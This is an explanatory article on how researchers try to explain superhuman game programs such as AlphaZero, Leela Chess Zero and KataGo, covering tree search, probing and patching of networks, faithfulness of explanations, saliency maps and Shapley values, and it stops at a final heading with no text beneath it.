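# Explaining superhuman game-playing programs: reverse engineering and post hoc explanation

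## What is there to explain when a program plays better than people?

Explaining superhuman game-playing programs is a small field within artificial intelligence research. It covers programs such as AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and KataGo, which play chess or Go better than any person and whose moves nobody can fully explain. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the reigning world chess champion, and for two decades afterwards the strongest chess programs judged positions by features that human experts had written and tuned. In December 2017 the company DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) and learned the rest by playing against itself. Leela Chess Zero (Leela or Lc0) is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero for chess. KataGo, by David Wu, applies much the same design to Go.

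The programmer of an older chess program could point to the line of code that lowered a position's score when the king was exposed. AlphaZero has no such line because its judgement comes from a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose millions of parameters (adjustable numbers) were set during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people specify how such a model learns but not what it learns. The paper uses "interpretability" for the effort to find out what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does, and "mechanistic interpretability" for the part that studies the model's internal mechanisms.

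### How an AlphaZero-style program chooses a move

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a player made of a neural network and a tree search. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for every legal move, along with a number between −1 (loss) and +1 (win) that estimates the result of the game. The part that produces the probabilities is called the policy network and the part that produces the estimate is called the value network, although in AlphaZero and Leela the two share all but their final layers. Leela's value network outputs separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. In the simplest version, according to Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, the program subtracts the loss probability from the win probability to get one number.

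The program uses tree search to try out sequences of moves before choosing its next move. The root of the tree is the current board position, and the branches are legal moves. Each round, or visit, starts at the root and follows moves downward until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position once. The program stores the move probabilities there for later visits and carries the value estimate back up the path, updating the running average of every position along it. When the allotted visits run out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

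At each position on the way down, a visit follows the move with the highest score under this rule:

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

- Q is the average of the value estimates that earlier visits brought back through this move, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is.
- P is the probability that the policy network gave the move.
- N is the number of visits that have already gone on from this position, and n is how many of them took this move.
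- c is a constant that sets the weight of the second term.

The second term is a bonus for moves that have a high probability from the policy network and few visits. It shrinks as n grows, so a move with a high P gets visited early but can't stay in front if its results are poor. Since a move with no visits has no average yet, AlphaZero counts its Q as 0, while Leela uses the average of the position above minus a deduction, on the assumption that untried moves are probably worse than those already tried. Programmers choose c by tuning. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) gives a value of 1.1 for KataGo, and in the settings that a DeepMind employee posted in the computer chess forum thread *Alphazero news*, c starts at 1.25.

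Suppose that c is 1.5 and that a position has had 100 visits, all through two moves. Move A has the highest P from the policy network, 0.60, and its 80 visits have averaged 0.10, a slight advantage. Move B has a P of only 0.05, but its 20 visits have averaged 0.50. The square root of 100 is 10, so A scores 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.60 × 10 / 81, or about 0.21, and B scores 0.50 + 1.5 × 0.05 × 10 / 21, or about 0.54. The next visit therefore goes to B, despite its low P. If the search stopped here, the program would still play A, because A has four times as many visits. But if both averages hold and we ignore the other legal moves, every further visit goes to B. After 61 more, B has 81 visits to A's 80, and the program would play B instead.

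Training uses the same search. AlphaZero began with random parameters and played both sides of every game, with 800 visits for each move. For every position it recorded π, the share of the visits that each move had received, and z, the final result (−1, 0 or +1). Training then adjusted the parameters to make this quantity smaller, where v is the value estimate and p(a) the policy network's probability for move a:

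(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Silver and colleagues also add a small penalty on large parameters. The squared term pulls the value estimate towards the result of the game. The sum is smallest when the policy network's probabilities equal the visit shares, so the network learns to approximate quickly what a slow search would produce. In the example, if the search had stopped after 161 visits, training would have pushed the probability of B from 0.05 towards 81/161, about one half. The improved network then guides a better search, which supplies better targets for the next round.

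AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised processors. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, winning 28 and drawing the other 72.

### The network alone is a weaker player

AlphaZero beat Stockfish using its network and search together. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) describe it as superhuman when the network works with tree search. They then study the network without search to get at what they call the "intuitive" aspect of chess play.

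Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured how much search contributes. They had programs with and without search play each other, 400 games per pair, and computed Elo ratings from the results. A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of about 64%. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, ran a similar tournament without search for a newer Leela network. They anchored their ratings to a program from the earlier tournament, so the two sets of ratings are roughly comparable.

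| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With a 400-visit search | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Leela, older network | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Leela, newer network | 2374 | 2466 | not in this test | Monroe and colleagues |

Search adds 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy network and 566 to Leela's. By the standard Elo formula, AlphaZero with search would take about 98% of the points in a match against its policy network alone, and Leela would take about 96%. Even the middle column involves a little search, since a program that plays from the value network evaluates the position after every legal move and picks the best move.

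None of these figures is a human rating, and the strength of Leela's network by human standards is harder to establish. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) call it grandmaster-level in the title of their paper, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) cite a bot on the chess site Lichess that played from a Leela policy network and reached ratings above 2600 in fast games. They judge this to be clearly below the best human players and far above most amateurs. But when Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) had the policy network from Jenner and colleagues' study play on Lichess for *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, it reached only 2099 at blitz and 2237 at the slower rapid games. Their bot picked its first five moves partly at random, which weakens play.

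The choice of opponents probably matters more. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network that performed about as well as Leela's policy network in the tournament, and its Lichess rating reached 2895 against people but 2299 against other bots. All this evidence seems to support calling the play "about grandmaster level" but not "superhuman".

A modest search is enough to change that. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a small Leela network searching 1,500 positions per move plays at about 3050 on the human scale. The estimate is indirect, because it relies on a match against a restricted Stockfish and someone else's benchmark of that program against people. But it leaves some room for error, since the strongest people have ratings of up to about 3000.

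Most studies of the internals nevertheless examine only the network, which limits what their results can explain. In the worked example, a perfect explanation of why the policy network gave move A a probability of 0.60 would explain a move that the full player rejects.

The network is still worth studying. A program can print its search tree, which shows that B overtook A because the positions after B had averaged 0.50. The tree doesn't show why the value network rated those positions so highly. The line between network and search may also be less sharp than the design suggests, since Jenner and colleagues report evidence that Leela's network represents later moves internally, even with no tree search running.

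### How Stockfish and KataGo differ

The Stockfish that AlphaZero beat in 2017 scored a position with a weighted sum of features that people had designed, such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. It then used alpha-beta search, which assumes the best reply at every turn and skips any branch it can prove to be worse than one already examined. Stockfish searched 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000. Alpha-beta passes a single extreme evaluation up to the root, so one badly misjudged position can decide the move, whereas AlphaZero averages over many evaluations, so individual errors tend to cancel.

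That description of Stockfish's evaluation is now out of date. According to Ruoss and colleagues, Stockfish 16 evaluates positions with a small, fast neural network, which its developers trained on the evaluations of an earlier version that used human chess heuristics. Monroe and colleagues write that most people still consider Stockfish the strongest engine, although Leela, with the newer type of network, beat it in the final of one knockout tournament and won two larger events with about 40 entrants each. Human ideas about chess reached Stockfish's network indirectly, through its training data. AlphaZero's network had no such source, so any human concept found in it must have come from self-play and the rules.

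KataGo lies between the two. It starts from random play, uses AlphaZero's selection rule and learns only from its own games, but Wu gave it several kinds of help specific to Go. Its network receives the arrangement of stones along with game-specific features that ordinary code computes from the position. Wu found that these features still improve learning significantly, even though AlphaZero manages without them. Anyone who finds a Go concept inside KataGo therefore has to check whether a programmer supplied it.

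The same caution applies to KataGo's training targets. AlphaZero's network learns from visit shares and final results. KataGo's also learns to predict who will own each point of the board at the end of the game, the final score, and the opponent's next move. Wu reasons that a lost game gives the network one bit of information, while an ownership map shows which region it misjudged. These extra targets were among the changes that let KataGo surpass ELF OpenGo, an earlier replication of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation. Because KataGo is trained directly to predict the opponent's next move, a trace of that move inside the network is to be expected.

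### What researchers can examine inside a network

A network works in layers, each of which uses the previous layer's numbers to compute new ones, called activations. The AlphaZero network that McGrath and colleagues studied has 20 layers, and each outputs 256 numbers for every square of the board, or 16,384 in all. The Leela network in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. Researchers can inspect every activation, but none is labeled with what it represents.

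Leela's current networks are transformers, like today's language models, and they process the 64 squares of the board the way a language model processes pieces of words. A step called attention updates each square's activations with information from the other squares, in proportions the network computes anew for each position. Monroe and colleagues give the example of a white rook on c1. One component of the attention gives weight to important pieces wherever they stand, another gives weight to squares a rook's move away, and together they give the most weight to a pinned black knight on c5. Because the activations belong to particular squares, researchers can study what the network computes at c5 separately from what it computes at c1.

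A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen property from a network's activations. McGrath and colleagues trained probes to tell from a layer's activations whether the side to move has both its bishops. If a probe does well on positions it was not trained on, the information is present at that layer in a form that is easy to read out. This does not show that the network uses the information to choose a move, and McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

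Interventions address the causal question by changing activations and observing the effect on the output. Researchers may remove activations (ablation) or replace them with the corresponding values from another position (patching). In a typical patching experiment, they run the network on a position and on a copy with one piece added or removed. They then take a single square's activations at one layer of the altered run and copy them into the original run. If the probability of the best move falls sharply, the network's output depended on information stored at that square in that layer.

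Single activations are often hard to interpret because each helps represent many things at once. To try to separate these, researchers train an auxiliary model that rewrites a layer's computation as a sum of many learned directions, called sparse features because only a few are active for any given input. Lin and colleagues found one in Leela's first layer that is active on squares that hold an enemy knight and, in their sample, nowhere else. Three chess players rated how consistently each unit responded to one kind of thing, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sparse features of this type averaged 4.15, and the network's own neurons averaged 2.05. Researchers can also subtract a sparse feature and measure how much the probability of a move changes.

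### Faithful, plausible and post hoc explanations

An explanation of a move is faithful if it matches what produced the move, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. A full record of the network's arithmetic for one position would be perfectly faithful but would help nobody. McGrath and colleagues cite a finding about a popular technique that produces pictures marking which parts of an input mattered most to a network. Its pictures for a trained model and an untrained one were visually indistinguishable. Because an untrained model has learned nothing, the pictures could not have shown what the trained model had learned, even if they looked sensible.

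Plausible explanations of a program's moves can be especially misleading in chess and Go, because strong players can find a sensible reason for almost any good move. A commentator may say that a sacrifice opens a file towards the enemy king, and this may be true of the position even if it played no part in how the program chose the move.

A post hoc explanation is one produced after the decision. The term refers only to timing, though people sometimes use it as a reproach, as if it meant a rationalisation. McGrath and colleagues count all work on an already trained network as post hoc, including attempts to recover its exact algorithms, and contrast it with building a model that is understandable from the start. Post hoc explanations can be entirely faithful. For any evaluation by the old Stockfish, one could list afterwards how much material, mobility and king safety had each contributed,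 and the list would add up to exactly the number the program had used. The list would not explain the search that followed. A neural network has no such ready-made list, and researchers have to test its internals to find out whether a proposed one is faithful.

Reverse engineering a trained network means working out the computation that produces its decisions, with evidence from the network's internals. For programs that play better than people, the question is which mechanisms behind their moves researchers have recovered, what evidence supports those findings, and where an explanation reflects what people find easy to understand rather than what the program computes. The answer may differ between a single move and a general skill, and between the network alone and the full player that uses it to search.

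## What would count as reverse engineering a game-playing program?

To reverse engineer a Go program completely, researchers would have to learn all the knowledge of Go encoded in it. Daniel Filan's *Challenge* (2021) set this task for readers of an AI safety forum. The best publicly available program at the time was KataGo. Entrants could build a program that was easier to understand, as long as it was still the best, and Filan offered a notional silver medal for understanding any program that held the top place from then on. He chose Go because Go programs plan. Most earlier work on the internals of neural networks had studied networks that only recognise things, such as objects in images.

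According to Filan, someone who had met the challenge could tell how the program would respond to a new strategy, such as mimic Go, without playing it out. In mimic Go, a player copies the opponent's moves on the opposite side of the board. Filan said such a person could also write a new program that plays just like the original, without copying its numbers.

*Adversarial policies in Go*, from the safety research organisation FAR AI, gives a real case for the first of these. It describes an opponent program that takes a small territory in one corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo and places weak stones there. KataGo, playing without search, gives itself a high probability of winning and passes before capturing the weak stones. The opponent passes too, and the game ends. Under the usual rules for computer Go, KataGo gets no points for territory that still has enemy stones in it, so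 it loses. An adequate explanation of KataGo would have let someone predict that early pass, but the opponent was instead produced by 34 million steps of training.

The second consequence has a loophole, because a fresh network trained to imitate KataGo would copy none of its numbers, yet nobody would understand it any better than the original. One participant in the longer discussion of *Challenge* proposed ruling out training altogether, so that the new program would have to match the best one with ordinary code written by a person.

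### Objections to the challenge

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that Filan was using the word "know" so broadly that it no longer had a clear meaning, and asked him to restate the challenge without it. The goal seemed "wildly unmanageable" to Ngo in some senses of the word, like turning an athlete's ingrained instincts into a set of statements. Filan replied that the statements could be of the form "it's a good idea to do x in case y". Ngo thought this amounted to reviving the old kind of AI, in which programmers wrote the rules by hand. Filan admitted that the challenge might not be realistic and said he would be surprised if it took less than ten person-years.

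A Go program learns about a position while it searches, so it matters what we mean by "know". A commenter called ESRogs gave the extreme example of a program that trains for a million years before it plays. At the start, it knows less about Go than ESRogs does. Filan proposed looking for what a program always knows and, separately, for a quick way to find out what it knows at a given moment. For KataGo, these two kinds of knowledge would roughly correspond to the trained network and the search tree.

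Even with a clear definition, there might be nothing that a person could learn. In the same discussion, a commenter called interstice suggested that much of the program's knowledge could be a weighted sum of 20,000 board features that happens to predict who wins. The weights may just be the numbers that work best, with no shorter rule that yields them. Donald Hobson similarly worried that the program might have memorised a huge list of rules for particular situations. Filan doubted this, since he recalled that networks that memorise random data learn along a different curve from normal ones. That seems a fair answer to Hobson, but it doesn't address interstice's point, because a weighted sum could be a general rule and still have no shorter form.

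Hobson also objected to the idea of predicting the program without running it, because for algorithms in general there is no other way to find out what they will do. If KataGo's computation is far too long to do by hand, and nobody can compute its moves by a drastically faster method, no person can work out its exact moves. Anyone who could work them out would also be able to play at least as well as KataGo.

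Filan conceded that the person could use a computer program they had written themselves, and that the description could be inexact if it captured all the relevant details. I think these concessions save the first consequence from Hobson's argument, because to predict FAR AI's result a person would only need to see that KataGo would pass too early, not calculate its exact moves.

The second consequence must be qualified in a similar way. Hobson pointed out that a program retrained from different random starting numbers would play about as well but often choose different moves. Those differences come from chance, so no principle of Go could predict them. A program rewritten from understanding alone could therefore match KataGo's strength and habits, but probably not every move.

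A commenter called Nisan proposed a "lazy" version of the goal, in which people would have a system that correctly explains any game, move, position or principle as the program understands it, without anyone holding all the knowledge at once. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, accepted a gigantic written record as long as people could read any part of it. Even an endgame table (a list of positions with their correct results) would meet that standard. The weighted sum is then less of an obstacle, since someone could ask only about the terms that matter in the current position. Another commenter, adamShimi, noted that they would still need to know what to ask.

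Filan broadly agreed with the commenter gjm, who thought the challenge was impossible if one human brain had to hold everything in usable form, but perhaps possible with a weaker target. The weaker target is a procedure that can almost always explain any given decision in a way people can understand, with the explanations of different decisions fitting a reasonably consistent framework. If the explanations didn't have to be consistent, the procedure could produce a new made-up reason for every move.

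### Finding mechanisms as biologists do

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?* (2017) takes a pessimistic view of explaining AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero. It holds that the program's knowledge is entirely implicit and that people can extract it only by playing against the program. The philosophers Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), are more hopeful about neural networks in general. They argue that researchers should study a sufficiently complex network as biologists study an organism, using several coordinated strategies instead of a single explanatory tool.

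Decomposition breaks an ability down into simpler functions. Localisation assigns each function to a part of the system, and recomposition rebuilds the system from those parts. Researchers go back and forth between these steps, revising their hypotheses.

Kästner and Crook's main example is a group of neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah and colleagues suspected that these neurons detected curves. They generated images that activated each neuron as strongly as possible, and sorted the neurons into families by what they responded to. They then followed the connections back to the input and found that early layers detect simple edges, and later layers combine the edges into lines and the lines into curves. The whole group spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters.

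Two checks support this explanation. First, the researchers tested whether the neurons were responding only to a few particular curved objects by showing them artificial curves with different colours and fills. The responses stayed the same. One of the researchers then set the weights of a small network by hand, following the proposed algorithm, and its responses to the same images closely resembled those of the original neurons. This is strong evidence about how one part of the network works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls for methods that go further by replacing the part of a network that researchers claim to understand with hand-written weights.

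Knowing a mechanism can also help with unfamiliar inputs, which is what Filan's first consequence requires. Kästner and Crook describe another image network, CLIP, that classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label as the important part doesn't explain why the network relied on the label rather than the fruit. Researchers then found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

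Kästner and Crook argue that people can understand a large, complicated network without studying every parameter, because the same patterns recur many times within it. If people lack the concepts to describe what they find, they can invent new ones, as scientists have always done. Biologists still don't fully understand the brain, but people who study networks can record every connection and run any experiment they like.

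Even very small networks can be hard to understand fully. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with at most 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. The Center's researchers say that the largest one they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, and that they tried and failed to fully understand one with 432. The Leela network in one study of look-ahead has about 109 million parameters.

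But the Center's standard for understanding is unusually strict. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that an explanation should never rely on the observed behaviour of the network or of any component. For instance, researchers cannot assume that two neurons rise and fall together because they did so on 100 samples. Ablation and patching experiments would fail this standard, since they consist of running the network on sample positions and observing the results. The failure at 432 parameters is therefore evidence against the prospect of complete understanding, but weaker evidence about whether experiments can establish a partial mechanism.

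### Why a convincing explanation is not enough

The researchers Kästner and Crook describe tested their account on the network itself. Asking people whether an explanation seems right is much easier, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that this cannot show whether the explanation is faithful, because people who could already tell how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation. People's approval measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote about language processing, but their argument applies equally to a grandmaster's approval of a chess explanation.

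They also advise against scoring explanations by how well they match reasons people have given. Such a score rewards the model for seeming to think as people believe it should, and is little help when the model makes a mistake. For example, no competent player would justify KataGo's early pass, but an explanation still has to account for it.

Measuring whether people perform better with the explanations doesn't show that the explanations are true either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that supposedly highlights the words that influenced a language model. When the model is right, the system highlights random meaningful words, and when it is wrong, random punctuation. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their results would improve even though every highlight was false.

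An explanation can also be faithful to the program but wrong about the game. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that even when a model is reliable and an explanation is perfectly faithful to it, the structure the explanation describes may be absent from the thing modelled. In chess, researchers might correctly find that a network favours a move because of an open file, when the move is good because it stops a threat on the other side of the board.

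Researchers often test faithfulness by comparing outputs. If the explanation is a procedure for choosing moves, they can count how often it chooses the same move as the program. If it is a sentence, they can give people the position and the sentence and ask them to predict the program's move. Jacovi and Goldberg trace these tests to an assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

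Two methods can reach the same answer by different steps. When a lone king chases a pawn that is running to promote, a player can work out whether the king will catch it by counting the moves one by one, or by imagining a square on the board with the pawn's path as one side and checking whether the king can step inside it. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) calls agreement on outputs behavioural faithfulness and agreement on the internal steps explanatory faithfulness. Reverse engineering aims for explanatory faithfulness.

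Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation to be completely faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must be inaccurate somewhere. They call for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and specifying the tasks or inputs for which an explanation holds. For example, an explanation of a chess network could be accurate in rook endgames but useless in the opening.

There is no agreed scale for measuring how faithful an explanation is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open problem because researchers have to use indirect measures that rest on different assumptions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that such measures can rank the same explanations in different orders. Reporting which tests an explanation has passed is therefore more informative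 than giving it a single score.

### Five tests applied to a rook move

The demands made so far suggest five tests, roughly in order of difficulty:

1. The explanation fits moves that the program has already played.
2. It predicts the program's moves in new positions.
3. Interventions on the parts of the network that it names change the output as it implies.
4. Those parts account for most of the computation behind the decision.
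5. A program written from the explanation can replace the network, or the part explained, and the play stays the same.

Suppose White moves a rook to d1, on an open file (a column of the board with no pawns), and the policy network gave this move a probability of 0.60. A commentator explains, "It moved the rook to control the open file." As a claim about the network, this means that some of its activations represent the file as open and raise the probability of the rook move.

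To see whether the claim fits past moves, researchers would search the program's games for positions where a rook could move to an open file. They would have to compare these with positions where a rook could move to a closed one, because a program that moves its rooks often will sometimes move them to open files anyway. Even a large difference would be weak evidence, because the games may contain many coincidences like the one in this position, where the move also attacks a black queen on d8. The commentator could also explain away every exception by saying that the program had a better move. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) holds that a check must be able to refute the explanation, and this one can hardly do so unless someone specifies the exceptions beforehand.

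Prediction is a harder test if the researchers write down what they expect before they run the network. They should choose new positions for which the rival reasons lead to different predictions. If the queen stands elsewhere and the file is still open, the commentator's claim implies that the rook move keeps a high probability, whereas "it attacked the queen" implies a drop. One pair of positions would not be enough, because moving a queen changes much else on the board. If people make the predictions, the researchers also need a second group who see the positions without the explanation, because strong players would often guess the rook move anyway.

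Neither of these tests involves looking inside the network. In the third, the researchers keep the position the same but change the activations that seem to represent the open file, setting them to the values they would have if pawns blocked it. Suppose the probability of the rook move falls from 0.60 to 0.25. Before accepting the explanation, the researchers should make an equally large change in a random direction, since almost any damage to a network can change its output. They should also check that the relative probabilities of moves unconnected with the file stay the same. The reverse experiment would set the activations for a closed file to the values they would have if it were open, which should raise the probability of moving a rook there.

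The fourth test keeps the named parts and disturbs everything else. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a completeness test that replaces all variables outside the explanation with values drawn from a baseline, such as other positions. Suppose that the rook move gets 0.10 when the researchers replace everything, and 0.20 when they leave only the open-file activations intact. The share of the effect that the explanation recovers is then

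(0.20 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.20

or one fifth. This doesn't contradict the large drop in the intervention. The open file may matter mainly in combination with other things, such as the queen on d8, and the replacement has removed those. An honest commentator would now say that the open file was one of the reasons. The share also depends on which positions supply the baseline, and a short explanation that scores well on average may leave out something that matters only in rare positions.

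For the replacement test, researchers would write ordinary code that checks each file for pawns and works out which rooks could control it. They would remove the network's own components for this task, feed the code's results to the later layers, and compare the move probabilities with the original network's over thousands of varied positions. A close match would show that the code does the same job as the components. To show that it works the same way, the researchers would also have to compare the intermediate steps, and even then a rival explanation might pass the same tests. The code must also be simple enough for a person to follow, because an exact copy of the components would pass too.

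All of this concerns only the policy network. To explain a move by the full player, the researchers would also have to run the tree search with and without the intervention and check whether most visits still go to the rook move.

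## What can be learned from a program's moves alone?

DeepMind has never released AlphaZero, so almost everyone outside the company has had to study it through its games. After the match against Stockfish, DeepMind invited two strong players, grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, to analyse its games. Their book *Game Changer* (2019) sorts AlphaZero's play into recurring patterns. In one, AlphaZero advances a rook's pawn along the edge of the board towards the enemy king, where it takes squares away from the king and supports a later attack. In another, AlphaZero gives up material to make its other pieces more active, even when it has no quick way to win the material back.

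The Gradient's *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2022), which draws on an interview with Sadler, reports that AlphaZero's ideas excited top players. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said that during games he thought about what AlphaZero would do. His team was among the first to use AlphaZero's ideas, and he didn't lose a classical game in 2019. The article suggests only that his use of these ideas and his unbeaten year may be connected, and nobody knows how he would have done without AlphaZero.

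The patterns are probably real, and anyone with enough games could check them by counting. But counting would show only that the program has a habit, which several mechanisms could produce. The policy network might give the pawn move a high probability from the start, or the value network might rate positions with an advanced rook's pawn more highly. Or the search might find a different concrete attack each time, and many of these attacks might happen to begin with the same pawn move.

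Commentary of this kind also depends on categories that people developed for human chess. If AlphaZero's network classifies positions differently, a grandmaster would still describe its play in terms of pawn marches and active pieces, and might overlook the moves that don't fit or treat them as exceptions. The title of the article compares experts who interpret such programs to fortune tellers reading tea leaves.

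One of Sadler's anecdotes illustrates the risk. Carlsen's assistant, Peter Heine Nielsen, told Sadler that the team had found a new idea by reasoning that since AlphaZero favored one thing, it might also favor another. Sadler was impressed, but he had never seen AlphaZero play that way. Although the idea may have been excellent chess, it was an untested guess about what AlphaZero would play.

Sadler's own method is closer to an experiment. He has engines play many games from the position he wants to understand, tries different scenarios, and looks for what the successful games have in common. He might conclude, for example, that one side has to exchange queens. In his view, engines can bring out the key points of a position but never the one that really matters, so a person has to find it in the games. The method is slow and relies on a grandmaster's judgement.

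### Removing pieces one at a time

Saliency maps automate a small part of this procedure. A computer changes the position slightly, runs the program again and scores each piece or square by how much the output changes. It then colours the board by score. Most versions need only the program's outputs, so they work even on a program that searches millions of positions.

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) discusses a position in which Stockfish plays a bishop to b6, attacking Black's queen and rook at once. The move works because a white knight on a4 protects the bishop. If we remove White's queen, which is on the other side of the board, Stockfish's evaluation drops sharply, so an older method that measures the change in evaluation marks the queen as important. But the queen has nothing to do with the bishop move, since removing it makes every move worse by about the same amount.

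To correct for this, Puri and colleagues first convert the program's estimates into shares. If Q(a) is the estimated result after move a, and m is the move the program played, then the share of m is

P(m) = exp Q(m) / Σ exp Q(a)

where the sum runs over the moves that are legal both with and without the piece. The drop in this share when the piece disappears is Δp. Removing the queen barely changes it, because all the estimates fall together.

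A second quantity, K, checks whether the removal has upset the comparison among the other moves. The method computes the shares again with m left out, before and after the removal, and measures how far apart the two sets are with a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is 0 when they are identical. The score of the piece, S, combines the two:

K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

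Suppose that removing the knight lowers the share of the bishop move by 0.60 and hardly affects the other moves, so that K is 0.90. The knight then scores 2 × 0.90 × 0.60 / 1.50, or 0.72. The queen, with the same K but a Δp of 0.02, scores about 0.04. Removing a black pawn on c6 makes a different bishop move attractive. If this lowers the share of the original move by 0.30 but brings K down to 0.20, the pawn scores 0.24. The formula uses a mean that stays low when either number is low, because an ordinary average of K and Δp would have given the queen 0.46, more than half the knight's 0.75.

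The knight's high score means that Stockfish's preference for the bishop move depends on the knight, but it doesn't show how Stockfish arrives at that preference. Puri and colleagues used a version of Stockfish that still had a hand-written evaluation, and this version probably searched the line in which Black takes an unprotected bishop. A policy network with no search could produce the same map if it had learned that such moves need a protected square.

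Puri and colleagues asked three experts rated above 2200 to mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles, then compared the maps with the majority view on each piece. The maps agreed well with the experts, with an area under the curve of 0.92 (guessing gives 0.5 and perfect agreement gives 1). The researchers also gave 15 puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000, who solved 57% without a map and 72% with one. Their average time fell from 78 seconds to 67 with a map.

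With maps from two older methods, the players solved only 41% and 25%, so a bad map can be worse than none. The 25% figure is doubtful because, according to the paper's text, the maps behind it helped slightly.

Neither test is strong evidence of faithfulness, for the reasons Jacovi and Goldberg gave. A puzzle has one correct move, so a map of the pieces behind that move hints at the answer even if the program relied on something else. In a tactical puzzle, the program and the experts probably do rely on the same pieces, because the move fails without them. A quiet move may have several good reasons, so the experts' marks would be much weaker evidence of what the program relied on.

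The map also cannot mark the open file as important in the earlier example of the rook move, because an empty square has no piece to remove. Puri and colleagues suggest adding pieces as well as removing them. Another limitation is that the method removes only one piece at a time. If two pieces guard the same square, removing either may change nothing, so both get low scores even though the move needs at least one of them.

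### Dividing the evaluation among the pieces

Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with such combinations. They were designed to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the people who took part. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, applies them to an engine's evaluation, converted to a probability that White wins. The method starts with only the two kings on the board, which counts as 0.5, and adds the other pieces in every possible order. A piece's score is the average change in the evaluation when that piece arrives:

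φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of pieces other than kings, S is a set of pieces already on the board, |S| is its size, and f is the evaluation. The sum is over every set S that does not contain piece i. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the pieces in S arrive before i.

Spinnato's simplest example has white rooks on e3 and e4 against a black queen on c6, with White to move and an evaluation of exactly 0.5. The calculation for the rook on e4 takes four comparisons:

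| Already on the board with the kings | Without the e4 rook | With it | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.500 | 0.983 | +0.483 | 1/3 |
| Rook on e3 | 0.980 | 0.997 | +0.017 | 1/6 |
| Queen | 0.017 | 0.277 | +0.260 | 1/6 |
| Rook on e3 and queen | 0.283 | 0.500 | +0.217 | 1/3 |

The weighted changes add up to about 0.28. The other rook also scores 0.28 and the queen −0.56, so the three scores cancel and leave the evaluation at 0.5.

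In the last row, taking the e4 rook off the actual board lowers White's chances by 0.217, less than the rook's score of 0.28. More than half of that score comes from the first row, a bare board where a single rook wins the game. Spinnato warns that the scores are averages over many hypothetical positions and don't give the effect of removing a piece from the real one. The two rooks also get the same score, although the queen pins the e4 rook to its king on f3 and leaves the other rook free.

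Shapley scores always add up to the evaluation, like the terms of the old Stockfish's weighted sum. But this is true for any function, so it is no evidence that the program computes its evaluation by adding terms.

The method also has practical problems. The number of sets doubles with each added piece, and Spinnato puts the limit at about 14 pieces besides the kings, which took five minutes on a laptop. Boards with more pieces need sampling, which can miss the combinations that matter. When a set produces an illegal position, the method switches the side to move, and if the position is still illegal, it enters 0.5. The method can never remove a king, so it could not give the king any credit in a game between Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov where the best move was a quiet king move to g1.

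### Checking the maps against the program

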